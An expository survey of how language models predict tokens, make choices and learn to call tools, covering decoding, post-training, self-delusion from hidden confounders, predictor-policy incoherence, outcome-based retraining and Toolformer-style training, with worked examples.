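# Whether Probabilistic Sequence Models Can Make Reliable Decisions and Use Tools in Context Without Understanding

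## Sequence models, decisions and the senses of understanding at issue

A large language model is a neural network that learns, from a very large body of text, to predict what comes next. Chat products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on these models. Developers now also connect them to calculators, search engines, code interpreters and office software, so that part of what a model writes runs as a command. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the textbook definition of such an agent as a model plus a harness. The harness, also called a scaffold, is the code around the model that builds its prompts, runs its tools and returns the results.

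Systems built to predict text now make choices that have consequences. This raises the questions of whether they can make those choices reliably and whether they need any understanding to do so. People often answer both questions at once with a slogan. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) collects several of these slogans, from "glorified autocomplete" to "proto-agents", and argues that each mistakes one real feature of the systems for the whole.

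### Predicting one token at a time

A sequence model assigns probabilities to the next item of a sequence, given the items so far. For a language model the items are tokens, which are words or parts of words. Van Duijn and colleagues use the example "Leiden is beautiful in summer." Splitting it at spaces and punctuation gives six tokens, and splitting it into characters gives thirty. A model that used only whole words would need an enormous vocabulary and still could not represent a word missing from it, while single characters make every text very long. Current models therefore keep common words whole and split rare ones, so that "Leiden" becomes "Lei" and "den". According to Together AI's *tokens and tokenization*, the vocabulary usually has between 50,000 and 200,000 tokens, plus a few reserved tokens that never come from a user's text. One of these may mark the start of a tool call, the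 structured text that the scaffold runs as a command.

The probability of a whole text is a product of one-step predictions:

P(x₁, x₂, …, x_T) = ∏ P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), with t running from 1 to T

Here xₜ is the token at position t, and the bar means "given". This is the chain rule of probability, which holds exactly for any distribution over sequences and so requires no assumptions about language. The difficulty is in estimating the factors. Older models estimated them from counts of how often one word followed another, and ignored all but the last word or two. A present-day network can process many thousands of tokens of context. Context means all the input the model has when it predicts: instructions, tool descriptions, earlier messages, tool results and its own earlier output.

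Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that fix its behaviour, so as to lower a loss. For a text of T tokens the loss is

L = −(1/T) ∑ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The loss is the average, over all positions, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the opening "So long and thanks for", where the next word is "all". If the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, the loss at that position is about 0.82. At a probability of 0.08 it would be about 2.5, and at certainty it would be zero. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct next token at each position.

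The loss measures only how well the model fits text. A model has to learn some arithmetic to finish "The square root of 4 is", and it may learn to write "he" after "The professor said that". Both lower the loss. During training, the model predicts each token from the correct preceding tokens, even if its own earlier predictions were wrong. In use, it continues from its own output, including any mistakes, without correction.

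At each step, the network produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. A decoding rule then picks a token, the software appends it to the context, and the process repeats. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same context always yields the same text, which Jurafsky and Martin describe as generic and often repetitive. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to its probability.

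Temperature controls how random the draw is. The software divides every score by the temperature, τ, before it applies the softmax. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, four candidates have scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, which at τ = 1 give probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The top candidate's probability rises to 0.59 at τ = 0.5 and to 0.95 at τ = 0.1. At τ = 10 it falls to 0.27, close to the 0.25 it would have if all four were equally likely.

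### How a distribution becomes a choice

Any question with a fixed set of answers can be turned into a comparison of next-token probabilities. To classify the sentiment of "I like Jackie Chan", Jurafsky and Martin give a model the sentence, with a few words indicating that its sentiment comes next, and compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative". The same comparison works when one of the candidates is the token that opens a tool call.

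Suppose an assistant's instructions describe a calculator, and a user asks for 4,817 × 392. The first row below gives made-up probabilities for the first token of the reply, and the other rows show how they might change in two different contexts.

| Context | Marker that opens a tool call | First digit of an answer | "The" | All other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,817 × 392, calculator described | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
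| 2 + 2, calculator described | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| 4,817 × 392, no calculator described | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.09 |

In the first context, greedy decoding opens a tool call. Sampling at a temperature of 1 opens one in about seven runs out of ten. In most of the other runs, the model starts writing its own answer, which may well be wrong for a product this large (1,888,264). A temperature of 0.5 would raise the probability of opening a call to about 0.93. The tokens after the opening marker determine which tool runs and on what input, and the chain rule applies to them too. If the rest of the call is correct with probability 0.95, then at a temperature of 1 the model makes a correct call with probability 0.70 × 0.95, or about 0.67.

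The table as a whole is a small policy, which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, defines as a function that maps each state to a probability distribution over actions. In the example, the state is the context, and the actions are calling the calculator and answering. The predictor needs no extra part to implement this policy. Lin likewise concludes that next-token prediction can implement a policy over actions when a model runs in a loop with tools. The 0.70 is the probability of a continuation, not an estimate of how likely the calculator is to help. Training determines whether the model assigns high probabilities to tool calls in the cases where a tool helps.

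### Pretraining and post-training

The phase described so far, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text, is called pretraining, and it produces a base model. Lambert shows how a base model behaves by giving Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continues with George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and some stray notes about the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made from a Llama 3.1 base model, answers the same prompt in two sentences and stops.

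Post-training makes the difference, and Lambert sorts it into three methods. Instruction tuning keeps the next-token loss but applies it to requests paired with good responses. In preference tuning, people compare responses, a second model learns to score responses as those people would, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The newest method replaces the learned score with a check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for a whole response it has written, whereas next-token training grades its prediction of each token in a reference text.

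This later training used to take little compute compared with pretraining. DeepSeek-R1, the model that made the third method popular, took about 147,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, roughly 5 per cent of the 2.8 million used to pretrain its base model. Lambert reports that the share has grown since, and that single research runs on reinforcement learning in 2026 can take 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. Most models in commercial use have gone through such training. As Lin stresses, it changes the same parameters that hold the model's knowledge, so it cannot be removed like a separate filter.

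"It only predicts the next token" is therefore a poor description of a deployed model, though it remains true of each step of its output. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that because pretraining minimises prediction error, all the model does is predict tokens, and so it cannot reason. The inference leaves out post-training and treats the objective that shaped a system as a full account of what the system does. Identifying the fallacy does not show that any model reasons or understands, only that one cannot tell from the training objective alone and has to examine the trained model.

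### Looking inside a model

Researchers can examine a language model by studying its internal computations. The model consists of layers, often dozens. Each token enters as a list of numbers, and each layer revises that list using information from the tokens around it, until the last layer produces the scores for the next token. The list that a layer computes at one position in the text is called an activation. Researchers can record activations and change them while the model runs.

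Millière and Buckner explain the two main methods, probing and intervention, using subject-verb agreement. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model should write "are", although the nearest noun is singular. To test whether the model tracks the subject's number, a researcher trains a probe, which is a simple classifier, to read "singular" or "plural" from the activations, using sentences where the answer is known. If the probe does well on new sentences, the information is present in the activations. This is only a correlation, since a network may carry information that doesn't affect its output. The researcher therefore erases the information about number, leaves the rest of the activation alone, and checks whether the model still chooses the right verbs. When Lasri and colleagues did this in 2022, the model's subject-verb agreement got worse, so it had been using the information the probe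 could read.

Mistakes provide a further test. Suppose the model writes a plural verb after a singular subject. If the probe reads "plural" at that point, and pushing the activation towards "singular" corrects the verb, then a wrong internal state probably caused the wrong word. Millière and Buckner treat this as evidence of misrepresentation, but only given a prior theory of what the internal state is supposed to track. Researchers can apply the same methods to any property they can label, including whether a tool call is about to follow.

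### Success, reliability and appropriate behaviour

Claims that a model "can" use tools or "can" make decisions conflate several things. One is average success, the share of tasks that a system completes, which measures the whole system, not just the model. GeneGPT, a research system that Lin cites, let an existing model query genomics databases and scored 0.83 on a set of genetics questions, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

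Reliability is dependable behaviour over repeated runs, reworded requests and faults, and an average success rate can hide unreliability. Suppose two assistants each complete 80 per cent of a hundred tasks. The first completes the same eighty every time and always fails the other twenty, while the second has an 80 per cent chance at every task on every attempt. Over five attempts at each task, the first gets eighty tasks right all five times and the second about thirty-three, because 0.8⁵ is roughly 0.33. Users of the first can at least learn which tasks not to give it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser and colleagues, 2026) borrows from aviation, nuclear power and similar fields to split reliability into four parts: consistency across runs, robustness when conditions worsen, predictability (whether the system can recognise when it is likely to fail) and safety. On safety,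 *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds that most agent failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic. It recommends measuring the whole course of a task, since the final result can look fine even when the agent did something dangerous along the way.

A model can behave consistently without responding appropriately when the situation changes. For example, a model that called the calculator for every arithmetic problem would score well on a test of long multiplication. If the calculator broke and returned 0 for every product, or the user asked only for a rough figure, the right action would change even though the problem looked the same, but the model would still call the calculator. Testing only familiar cases therefore cannot show whether a model is following a fixed habit or responding to circumstances. Millière and Buckner report that language models' success is often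 brittle in this way, and that a superficial change of wording can make performance collapse. They also warn against concluding from a failed test that a model lacks the ability at issue, because it may have failed for unrelated reasons.

### Four senses of understanding

The word "understanding" has at least four uses in this debate.

Some people use "understanding" to mean connecting words to the things they stand for. The classic difficulty is Stevan Harnad's grounding problem (1990), in which someone who learns a language from a dictionary alone goes from symbols to other symbols and never reaches the things they stand for. *What does it mean to understand language?* (2025) draws a related distinction within the human brain. It proposes that the brain's language system builds only a shallow representation of meaning, so deeper understanding needs other systems as well.

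Others use "understanding" to mean having a world model, an internal representation that a system can use to predict how its surroundings will change, including after its own actions. Millière and Buckner start with a weaker requirement, that the representation mirror the structure of its domain and that the system's success depend on it. Stricter versions require global coherence or use in planning. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) instead proposes levels of understanding, from having a concept, through tracking changing facts, to finding a compact principle that connects those facts.

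A third use of "understanding" refers to flexible performance. Lin calls this functional understanding, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks. In this sense, whether a system can make reliable decisions without understanding is partly a question about the word's meaning, because a system that acted well across enough changed situations would understand by definition. How many situations are enough remains open. In the two previous senses, it is a real question whether the performance could exist without the grounding or the model.

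The last sense of understanding is conscious comprehension, the experience of taking in what a sentence means. In one survey, 67 per cent of US adults attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT, whereas Millière and Buckner find an emerging consensus among philosophers and cognitive scientists that current language models are unlikely to be conscious. Most of the evidence about decisions and tool use does not bear on this question. Task scores record what a system does, and probes and interventions show which information it uses, but none of these methods detects experience.

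## Why a good predictor can choose badly, and how training on outcomes repairs it

A model that predicts an expert's next action can act in the expert's place if software carries out the actions it predicts. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that can play chess by predicting a grandmaster's moves. Such a player is often worse than the quality of its predictions would suggest, even if they are perfect.

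*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) starts from the common complaint that sequence models "lack the understanding of the cause and effect of their actions" and traces it to a specific mistake in inference. Understanding here means having a world model, in particular one that correctly predicts the consequences of the system's own actions.

### Acting by conditional prediction

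The Decision Transformer is the plainest case of a predictor that acts. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, took the type of network behind GPT language models and trained it on records of play instead of text. Each record is a sequence of three kinds of item:

R₁, s₁, a₁, R₂, s₂, a₂, …, R_T, s_T, a_T

Here sₜ is the state at step t, such as the picture on a game's screen, and aₜ is the action the player took. Rₜ is the return-to-go, the sum of all rewards from step t to the end of the record. The network learns to predict each action from the items before it. Because the sequence includes the returns, the network learns what players tended to do in games that went on to score 10 points, and what they did in games that went on to score 90, without anyone labeling the actions as good or bad.

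To make the network play well, the operator writes a high return at the start of the sequence, followed by the current state. The network predicts an action and the software carries it out. The software then subtracts any reward from the requested return, appends the new state and has the network predict the next action. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with finding the shortest path through a graph of connected points, where every step before the goal costs one point. They trained the model only on random walks, none of which were generated to find a shortest path. When they requested the highest possible return, the model produced shortest paths.

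The method also worked on harder tasks. Chen and colleagues trained the Decision Transformer on four Atari games, using 1 per cent of the recorded experience of another game-playing system. On a scale where a professional player scores 100, it scored 267.5 on Breakout, against 211.1 for a leading conventional method. The two methods scored about the same on two other games, but the Decision Transformer was far behind on Qbert, at 15.4 against 104.2.

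Asking a model for a high return can lead to bad choices when returns depend partly on luck. Suppose a game offers a safe option that always pays 5 and a gamble that pays 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. A model asked for a return of 10 will always gamble, because every record with that return contains a gamble. Its average return will be 1. Karwowski and Douglas (2025), in *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models*, explain that conditioning on success also conditions on favorable behavior by the environment. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, names a different problem, stitching, as the method's central limitation. Stitching means joining the good opening of one record to the good ending of another.

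### A guess that becomes evidence

Even without luck in the environment, a predictor can go wrong when the expert knew something missing from the records. Ortega and colleagues show this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. The prize is equally likely to be in either box, and θ is the number of the box that holds it. An expert who knows θ always opens the right box, so P(a | θ) is 1 if a = θ and 0 otherwise. The records show which box the expert opened and what was in it, but not θ.

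A model trained on these records predicts the expert perfectly well. Before the expert moves, either box is equally likely:

P(a = 1) = 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 1/2

Once the expert opens box 1, the model can work out where the prize must be:

P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2) = 1

It therefore predicts the prize with certainty, P(prize | a) = 1. That is correct, because the expert knew.

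Suppose the model now chooses a box itself. It has no information about θ, so it picks one at random, say box 1. Its context now contains "box 1", exactly as it would if the expert had opened that box, so the same calculation gives P(prize | a) = 1. The result would be the same for box 2, yet the true chance is 1/2. This error, called self-delusion, occurs because the model treats its own action as evidence about θ, which it never observed.

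The remedy depends on the difference between conditioning and intervening. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, explain it with a lawn sprinkler whose use depends on the season. A farmer who notices that the sprinkler is on learns something about the season, and therefore about the likely rain. A farmer who turns it on learns nothing about either. The notation do(a) marks an action of the second sort. It removes the usual link between the action and its causes, so the probability of each hidden state stays where it was:

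P(prize | do(a)) = ∑ P(prize | θ, a) P(θ) = 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 1/2, summing over θ

The two treatments also differ in the probability the model should assign to each value of θ after a result, o. Dividing each product in the table by its sum over all values of θ gives a probability. The last column applies the formulas to the five-armed slot machine described below.

| Treatment of the model's past action | Belief in θ is proportional to | Belief that arm 3 is best, after one pull of it that pays nothing |
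|---|---|---|
| Conditioning | P(θ) × P(a ∣ θ) × P(o ∣ θ, a) | 0.33 |
| Intervening | P(θ) × P(o ∣ θ, a) | 0.08 |

Intervening removes P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would have taken this action if θ were true, but keeps the term for the result. A model can therefore learn from the result of its action, but not from its choice of that action.

In Ortega and colleagues' slot-machine example, one arm pays out with probability 0.75 and the other four with 0.25. The expert knows the best arm and pulls it 60 per cent of the time, and each of the others 10 per cent. The model starts with a probability of 0.20 that any given arm is the best. If it pulls arm 3 and wins nothing, its belief that arm 3 is the best should fall. The belief does fall if the model treats its pull as an intervention, but it rises if the model conditions on the pull as evidence. Conditioning on the pull multiplies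 the odds of arm 3 over any other arm by 0.6/0.1, or 6, and the loss multiplies them by only 0.25/0.75, or 1/3, so each losing pull doubles the odds of the arm that lost.

Three sample runs of twenty pulls per treatment show the effect. One conditioning player pulled a bad arm nineteen times and won five times, another settled on a different bad arm, and only the third found the best one. All three intervening players tried several arms and ended up mostly pulling the best one.

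The same argument applies to text, where θ stands for whatever the writer knew but did not write down. Douglas and colleagues imagine a language model that must name the author of a research paper and, being unsure, guesses "Maxwell". People who write that Maxwell is the author of a paper usually know it, so the text that follows normally treats Maxwell as the author. The model therefore continues as if its guess were correct and adds further claims based on it.

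### A perfect predictor of weak players

A model can also choose badly when nothing is hidden. Douglas and colleagues show this with a game in which a player picks a diamond or a heart on each of three turns. Three diamonds always win, so playing them is the best plan. Any sequence that opens with a heart wins with probability 1/2, and every other sequence loses.

Suppose a model learns from players who pick every card at random. After an opening diamond, such players go on to pick two more diamonds only a quarter of the time, so they win with probability 1/4. After an opening heart they win with probability 1/2. To get a player out of this model, the operator conditions it on winning, as with the Decision Transformer:

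P(diamond first | win) = (1/2 × 1/4) / (1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 1/3

The model therefore opens with a heart, the worse card, with probability 2/3. This probability correctly describes past winners, two-thirds of whom opened with a heart.

But the model would not have played like those random players after an opening diamond. Every winner who opened with a diamond went on to play two more, so the conditioned model would do the same and win every time. Its first choice is based on a forecast of the random players' later choices, not its own. Karwowski and Douglas distinguish between the action that is best if the players in the data make the remaining choices and the action that is best if the model itself makes them. Conditioning addresses the first case, but playing well depends on the second. Douglas and colleagues call this mismatch predictor-policy incoherence. It usually makes the model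 too cautious, so the model avoids plans that need several good moves in a row, even when it could carry them out.

### Why more records do not help

In both games the model already predicts its data as well as anyone could, so neither more data nor a larger network would change what it learns. A million more records from the expert would still all end with a prize, and a million more random players would still do badly after an opening diamond. *Shaking the foundations* makes the general point that the bias from a hidden variable remains even if the data contain every possible sequence, because the expert's knowledge shaped how often each one occurs. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) describes demonstrations as coming from an observational distribution, whereas an imitator that acts produces an interventional one.

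An expert who is available during training can help. Ortega and colleagues propose that the model act first and that the expert then reveal the right action. The model's own action goes into its context, while the loss depends on the probability the model gave to the expert's action. The model then learns that its past actions carry no information about θ. Stored records cannot replace the expert, because if the model opens box 2 and the record continues from box 1, the record does not show what should come next.

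The same difficulty now arises in training language models. In on-policy self-distillation, one copy of a model has the worked solution in its context and teaches another copy that lacks it. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of the method, describes the "imitation gap" that occurs when a teacher acts on information its student can't get. It also reports that a teacher with the answer stops hesitating, which sets a bad example for the student, because without the answer it has good reason to hesitate.

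*PAST* (2026) proves that even a perfect teacher may teach a student nothing. In its example, the student must write a string of identical bits but chooses each bit by tossing a fair coin, so with ten bits it succeeds on average once in 512 attempts. The teacher knows the last bit of the student's string in advance and repeats that bit throughout, which always succeeds. At each position, the student sees only its own earlier bits, which give no information about the last one. Averaged over many strings, the teacher's advice is therefore half zeros and half ones. The student already writes zeros and ones equally often, so training leaves it unchanged.

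### Retraining on the model's own actions

Feedback from the environment provides the information missing from the records. If the model opens boxes in a thousand fresh rounds of the prize-or-frog game and its results are recorded, about five hundred rounds will end with a frog. A model retrained on all thousand rounds learns that P(prize | a) = 1/2, the correct value for its own actions, without anyone revealing θ. This requires only that the prize's position varies independently of the model's choice and that the record shows the real result.

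In the card game, retraining means letting the conditioned model play, keeping the games it wins, and training on them. The table shows a few rounds of this procedure, starting from the random players.

| Policy | Opens with a diamond | Completes three diamonds after that opening | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random players | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| Conditioned on winning | 1/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Retrained once | 1/2 | 1 | 3/4 |
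| Retrained twice | 2/3 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Retrained three times | 4/5 | 1 | 9/10 |

The first conditioning improves the model's choice of later cards but makes its opening worse. From then on, a diamond opening always wins in the model's own games and a heart opening wins half the time, so each round of retraining doubles the odds of opening with a diamond. Douglas and colleagues prove that this process converges on an optimal policy in finite games of fixed length with a win-or-lose reward at the end. The starting model must give every action some probability in every state, because retraining can't reinforce a move that never occurs. Karwowski and Douglas extend the theory and show that, when actions have fixed consequences, retraining is equivalent to lowering a temperature, which concentrates probability on the actions with the best prospects.

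Douglas and colleagues also ran two experiments with small transformers. The first used a padlock with 15 switches. Ten digits of its code were always the same and five changed from game to game. The experts in the training records knew the whole code, so their last few flips always opened the lock. The model was not given the last five digits, but after flipping those switches itself, it predicted that the lock would open. The divergence between its predictions about the lock and the true probabilities was 1.39 after training on the experts and 0.18 after further training on its own attempts.

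The model's success rate at opening the lock rose only from 16.3 to 17.1 per cent. One would expect this from the prize-or-frog game, because feedback corrects a false belief about an action but does not supply the missing code. The expert records were still useful, since a model that learned from random attempts alone opened the lock in only 0.05 per cent of games.

The second experiment used tic-tac-toe against an opponent that moved at random. The model first learned from all 255,168 possible games. When it moved first and the researchers conditioned it on winning, it scored 0.71, counting a draw as half a win. Two rounds of retraining on its own games raised this to 0.83. The incoherence measure fell from 4.48 to 4.05, then rose to 4.63. The theory predicts a fall only in the long run, so this does not contradict it. Play improved after retraining, but the experiment does not confirm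 that reduced incoherence was the cause.

### When the problem disappears

Self-delusion requires a hidden variable that influenced both the expert's action and the result. If each box had a label naming its contents, and the records included that label, the model's own choice would add no information about θ, so conditioning and intervening would give the same answer. The context can also reveal θ indirectly. If it includes the research paper's title page, a language model doesn't have to guess the author, and the title page is clear evidence against a stray "Maxwell". Ortega and colleagues accept that in many practical tasks the observations are informative enough to make the error negligible.

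A long enough history can also partly fix this problem. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) uses policies that infer from the history what the expert could see, and proves a bound on how much worse the imitator performs than the expert.

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, trained one of Google's Gemma2 language models to imitate an expert on a similar slot-machine task. Their expert was an algorithm that chooses each arm from the visible record of past pulls and rewards, with a bonus for arms it has seldom tried. The model did about as well as the algorithm. Imitation failed in Ortega and colleagues' example, where the expert knew the best arm from the start. Whether imitation works therefore depends on whether the imitator has the information that guided the expert.

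Incoherence needs a different fix, because it arises even when everything is visible. It decreases when the context singles out competent players, because the model's predictions of later moves are then closer to the moves it will actually make. Douglas and colleagues expect incoherence to persist on tasks where nothing in the context can single out such players.

### Tests in language models

Language models respond to the actions in their context as if those actions were informative. Schmied and colleagues gave Gemma2 models invented histories of play on a ten-armed slot machine, in which one action appeared many times regardless of its reward. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, chose the most frequent action 96 per cent of the time. The 27-billion-parameter model did so only 14 per cent of the time, although it stuck too readily to the best arm it had tried so far. Conditioning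 on its own past actions would make the small model behave this way, but so would simply copying frequent words, which requires no inference about an expert.

Newer models can err in the opposite direction, by balancing out their past actions instead of repeating them. In *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), models had to choose between two actions with stated probabilities ten times in a row, and could see their earlier choices. Those choices should have had no effect on the next one. At a probability of 1/2, independent draws would switch actions about half the time, but five of the models switched 80 to 99 per cent of the time. Google's Gemma 4 picked each action exactly five times in all 48 of its sequences, whereas independent draws would do so in about 12.

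*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes a more direct test, using statements in the model's own reasoning. The experiment cut off reasoning about a grid game at 240 points and added a sentence. In one version, the sentence said that a second look at the grid had shown the model's second choice to be the correct move. This moved probability towards that choice, though less so late in the reasoning, and comparison with a neutral sentence indicated that the content was responsible, not the extra text. The model therefore gave weight to an observation it had never made.

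The false certainty in the toy examples most closely resembles hallucination, the confident statement of falsehoods. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) examined nine models at the point where each committed to an answer. In 16 to 47 per cent of the wrong answers, the model had given the correct answer a probability of at least 0.2. Many false statements thus begin as a random choice between plausible answers, like the choice of a box, and the text then contains only the answer that was drawn.

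*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured what happens after a model makes a false claim. In Alibaba's Qwen3 models, uncertainty about the next token jumped at the first false claim but halved within one token, while disagreement with a stronger model took three to five tokens to halve. A false claim also made the next claim more likely to be false, by a factor of 1.08 in the smallest model and 1.71 in one with 8 billion parameters. The title overstates the problem, because larger models made far fewer false claims to begin with. Chakrabarti's figures imply that even directly after a false claim, the rate of false claims fell from about 80 to about 50 per cent as model size increased.

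A harder topic could produce runs of errors without any self-delusion, so Chakrabarti also intervened. After a model began making errors, the software steered it away from tokens on which its disagreement with the stronger model was unusually large or small, while holding the average disagreement fixed. Later false claims fell by 35 to 74 per cent across six models. What a model writes after its first mistake therefore probably helps cause the later ones. The experiment does not isolate the effect of treating a guess as the word of someone who knew, and the correction depended on a better-informed model.

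The evidence on incoherence is more limited. The theory covers a model of one well-defined environment, conditioned on an explicit goal. Karwowski and Douglas describe how prompting a language model relates to this kind of conditioning, and how both relate to reinforcement learning, as an open problem. It is still a hypothesis that a language model is too cautious because it predicts that a weaker writer will finish its plan.

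### What feedback from outcomes repairs

*Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) points out that language agents trained only on demonstrations never see the result of an action the expert did not take, so they have little basis for choosing what to do after a mistake. Training on outcomes supplies those results. Schmied and colleagues used reinforcement learning on rewards from the slot machines. With up to ten repetitions in the context, the share of choices that repeated the frequent action fell from 70 to 35 per cent, though it stayed high after long runs of repetition. In tic-tac-toe, similar training raised the 2-billion-parameter model's average return against a random opponent from 0.15 to 0.75.

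*Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) describes three recent methods, ECHO, PaW and DGS-WM, that also train an agent to predict the real observations that follow its own actions. In the notation above, they train on P(o | do(a)). If false beliefs about consequences were the main obstacle, better predictions should lead to better choices.

*Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (Che, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. The study trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with different rewards. One copy earned rewards for predicting the true next observation, another earned them for matching an observation from an unrelated moment, and a third earned them by coin toss.

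| Reward during training | Correct predictions | Success in a single attempt | Tasks solved at least once in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% |
| Matching the true observation | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% |
| Matching an unrelated observation | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% |
| Coin toss | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% |

Learning the wrong consequences lowered the agent's single-attempt success by less than three points. All three trained models weighed more alternatives before acting, made fewer invalid moves and spent less time in loops, and these changes didn't depend on accurate predictions. None of the rewards depended on completing the task, so the experiment doesn't show how much real outcome feedback adds. But it does show that an agent can perform better after training without learning what its actions do. The gains in tic-tac-toe may not reflect such learning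 either.

Outcome training also corrects only what the score penalises. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that most tests of language models reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. Suppose the prize-or-frog game gives one point for the prize and nothing for a frog or for declining to choose. A model that gives each box a 1/2 chance of holding the prize should still open one every time, because guessing earns half a point on average. If a frog instead scores minus two, guessing loses half a point on average, and the model should decline to choose even though its probabilities are the same.

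## How models learn to use tools

A tool call is only text until the scaffold, the software loop around the model, runs it. Tool use therefore depends on the scaffold and on training the model to write suitable calls.

### One call from start to finish

Suppose a user asks how many screws there are in 4,817 boxes of 392. Before the question, the scaffold places a description of each available tool in the context. For a calculator, it might read:

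```
{"name": "calculator",
 "description": "Evaluates an arithmetic expression exactly.",
 "parameters": {"expression": "string"}}
```

The notation is JSON, a common format for structured data. The model then predicts the next token as usual. If that token is the marker that opens a tool call, the model goes on to write the call itself:

```
{"name": "calculator", "arguments": {"expression": "4817 * 392"}}
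```

A second marker closes the call. When it appears, the scaffold pauses the model and checks that the call is valid JSON, that a tool with this name exists and that the arguments match the tool's description. The scaffold then runs the calculation and adds the result, `1888264`, to the context as text. The model then resumes predicting, and the most likely continuation is a sentence giving that number. The model's parameters haven't changed, but it now only has to copy a number from its context instead of multiplying.

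If the call fails, the scaffold returns an error message in place of the result. In *TORL*, Li, Zou and Liu (2025) shortened each message to its last line, such as "NameError: name 'a' is not defined". The format of the call varies between models. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) used the built-in call formats of five open models, but had to write their own prompt for Google's Gemma 3, which did not reliably support a built-in format.

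Unlike the model's own guess in the prize-or-frog game, a tool result is real evidence, as long as the tool works.

### Learning from prediction alone

Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) showed in *Toolformer* that a model can use its own next-token loss to select useful tool calls. They started from GPT-J, an open model with 6.7 billion parameters. For each tool, they wrote a prompt with a few examples, which GPT-J used to insert possible calls into ordinary web text. In their format, a sentence about seeds might become "Of 250 seeds, 85 (or [Calculator(85 / 250) → 0.34] 34%) sprouted." Software then ran each call and tested whether the result made the following words easier for the model to predict.

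The test uses a weighted version of the usual loss. If the call stands just before token xᵢ, and z is some extra text placed in front of the passage, the loss is

L(z) = −∑ wₜ log P(xᵢ₊ₜ | z, x₁, …, xᵢ₊ₜ₋₁), with t running from 0 to 4

The weights wₜ are 5/15, 4/15, 3/15, 2/15 and 1/15, so only the next five tokens count, and the nearest counts most. The method compares two quantities:

L⁺ = L(call with its result)

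L⁻ = the smaller of L(nothing) and L(call without its result)

It keeps the call if L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ δ, where δ is a threshold set for each tool. The table shows this rule applied to the seeds, with made-up probabilities and "34" treated as one token.

| Text placed in front | Probability of "34" | Weighted loss on "34" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Call without its result | 0.08 | 0.84 |
| Call with its result | 0.80 | 0.07 |

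If the other four predictions stay the same, the result lowers the loss by 0.84 − 0.07 = 0.77. The baseline is 0.84 because the question alone already lowers the loss a little, and the method counts only the further reduction from the answer. This call would pass a threshold of 0.5 but not one of 1.0. In the real data, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1.0 cut the number of calculator examples from 3,680 to 994.

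Schick and colleagues then trained GPT-J on the text with the surviving calls left in, using the ordinary loss. The resulting model, Toolformer, writes calls in the kinds of places where they had helped prediction. The researchers also applied the procedure to smaller models, with 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters, and found that tools began to help at about 775 million. Below that size, models did about as well without tools, except that Wikipedia search helped somewhat.

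This training signal rewards any information that makes the next few words more predictable, even when it isn't useful. For example, one web page contained the phrase "fast train to success". The model searched Wikipedia for it and got a passage about a 1971 pop single. That passage lowered the loss by 0.92, more than the 0.70 from a sensible translation of a page title. The signal also doesn't account for the resources a call uses. Because the method generates each call separately, its examples never show one tool's output being used as another's input.

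How often Toolformer called a tool depended heavily on the decoding rule. In the main tests, the software started a call whenever the opening marker was among the ten most likely tokens, and the model used a tool on 98.1 per cent of one set of factual questions. Under greedy decoding, it used one on 40.3 per cent. It did better than average on the questions it then answered without a tool, so its tool use was somewhat selective. This selectivity disappeared under the top-ten rule.

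### Training on examples of calls

According to *PRIOR* (Hu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), recent systems commonly learn in two stages. They first imitate complete examples of tool use, and reinforcement learning then adjusts how they use the tools.

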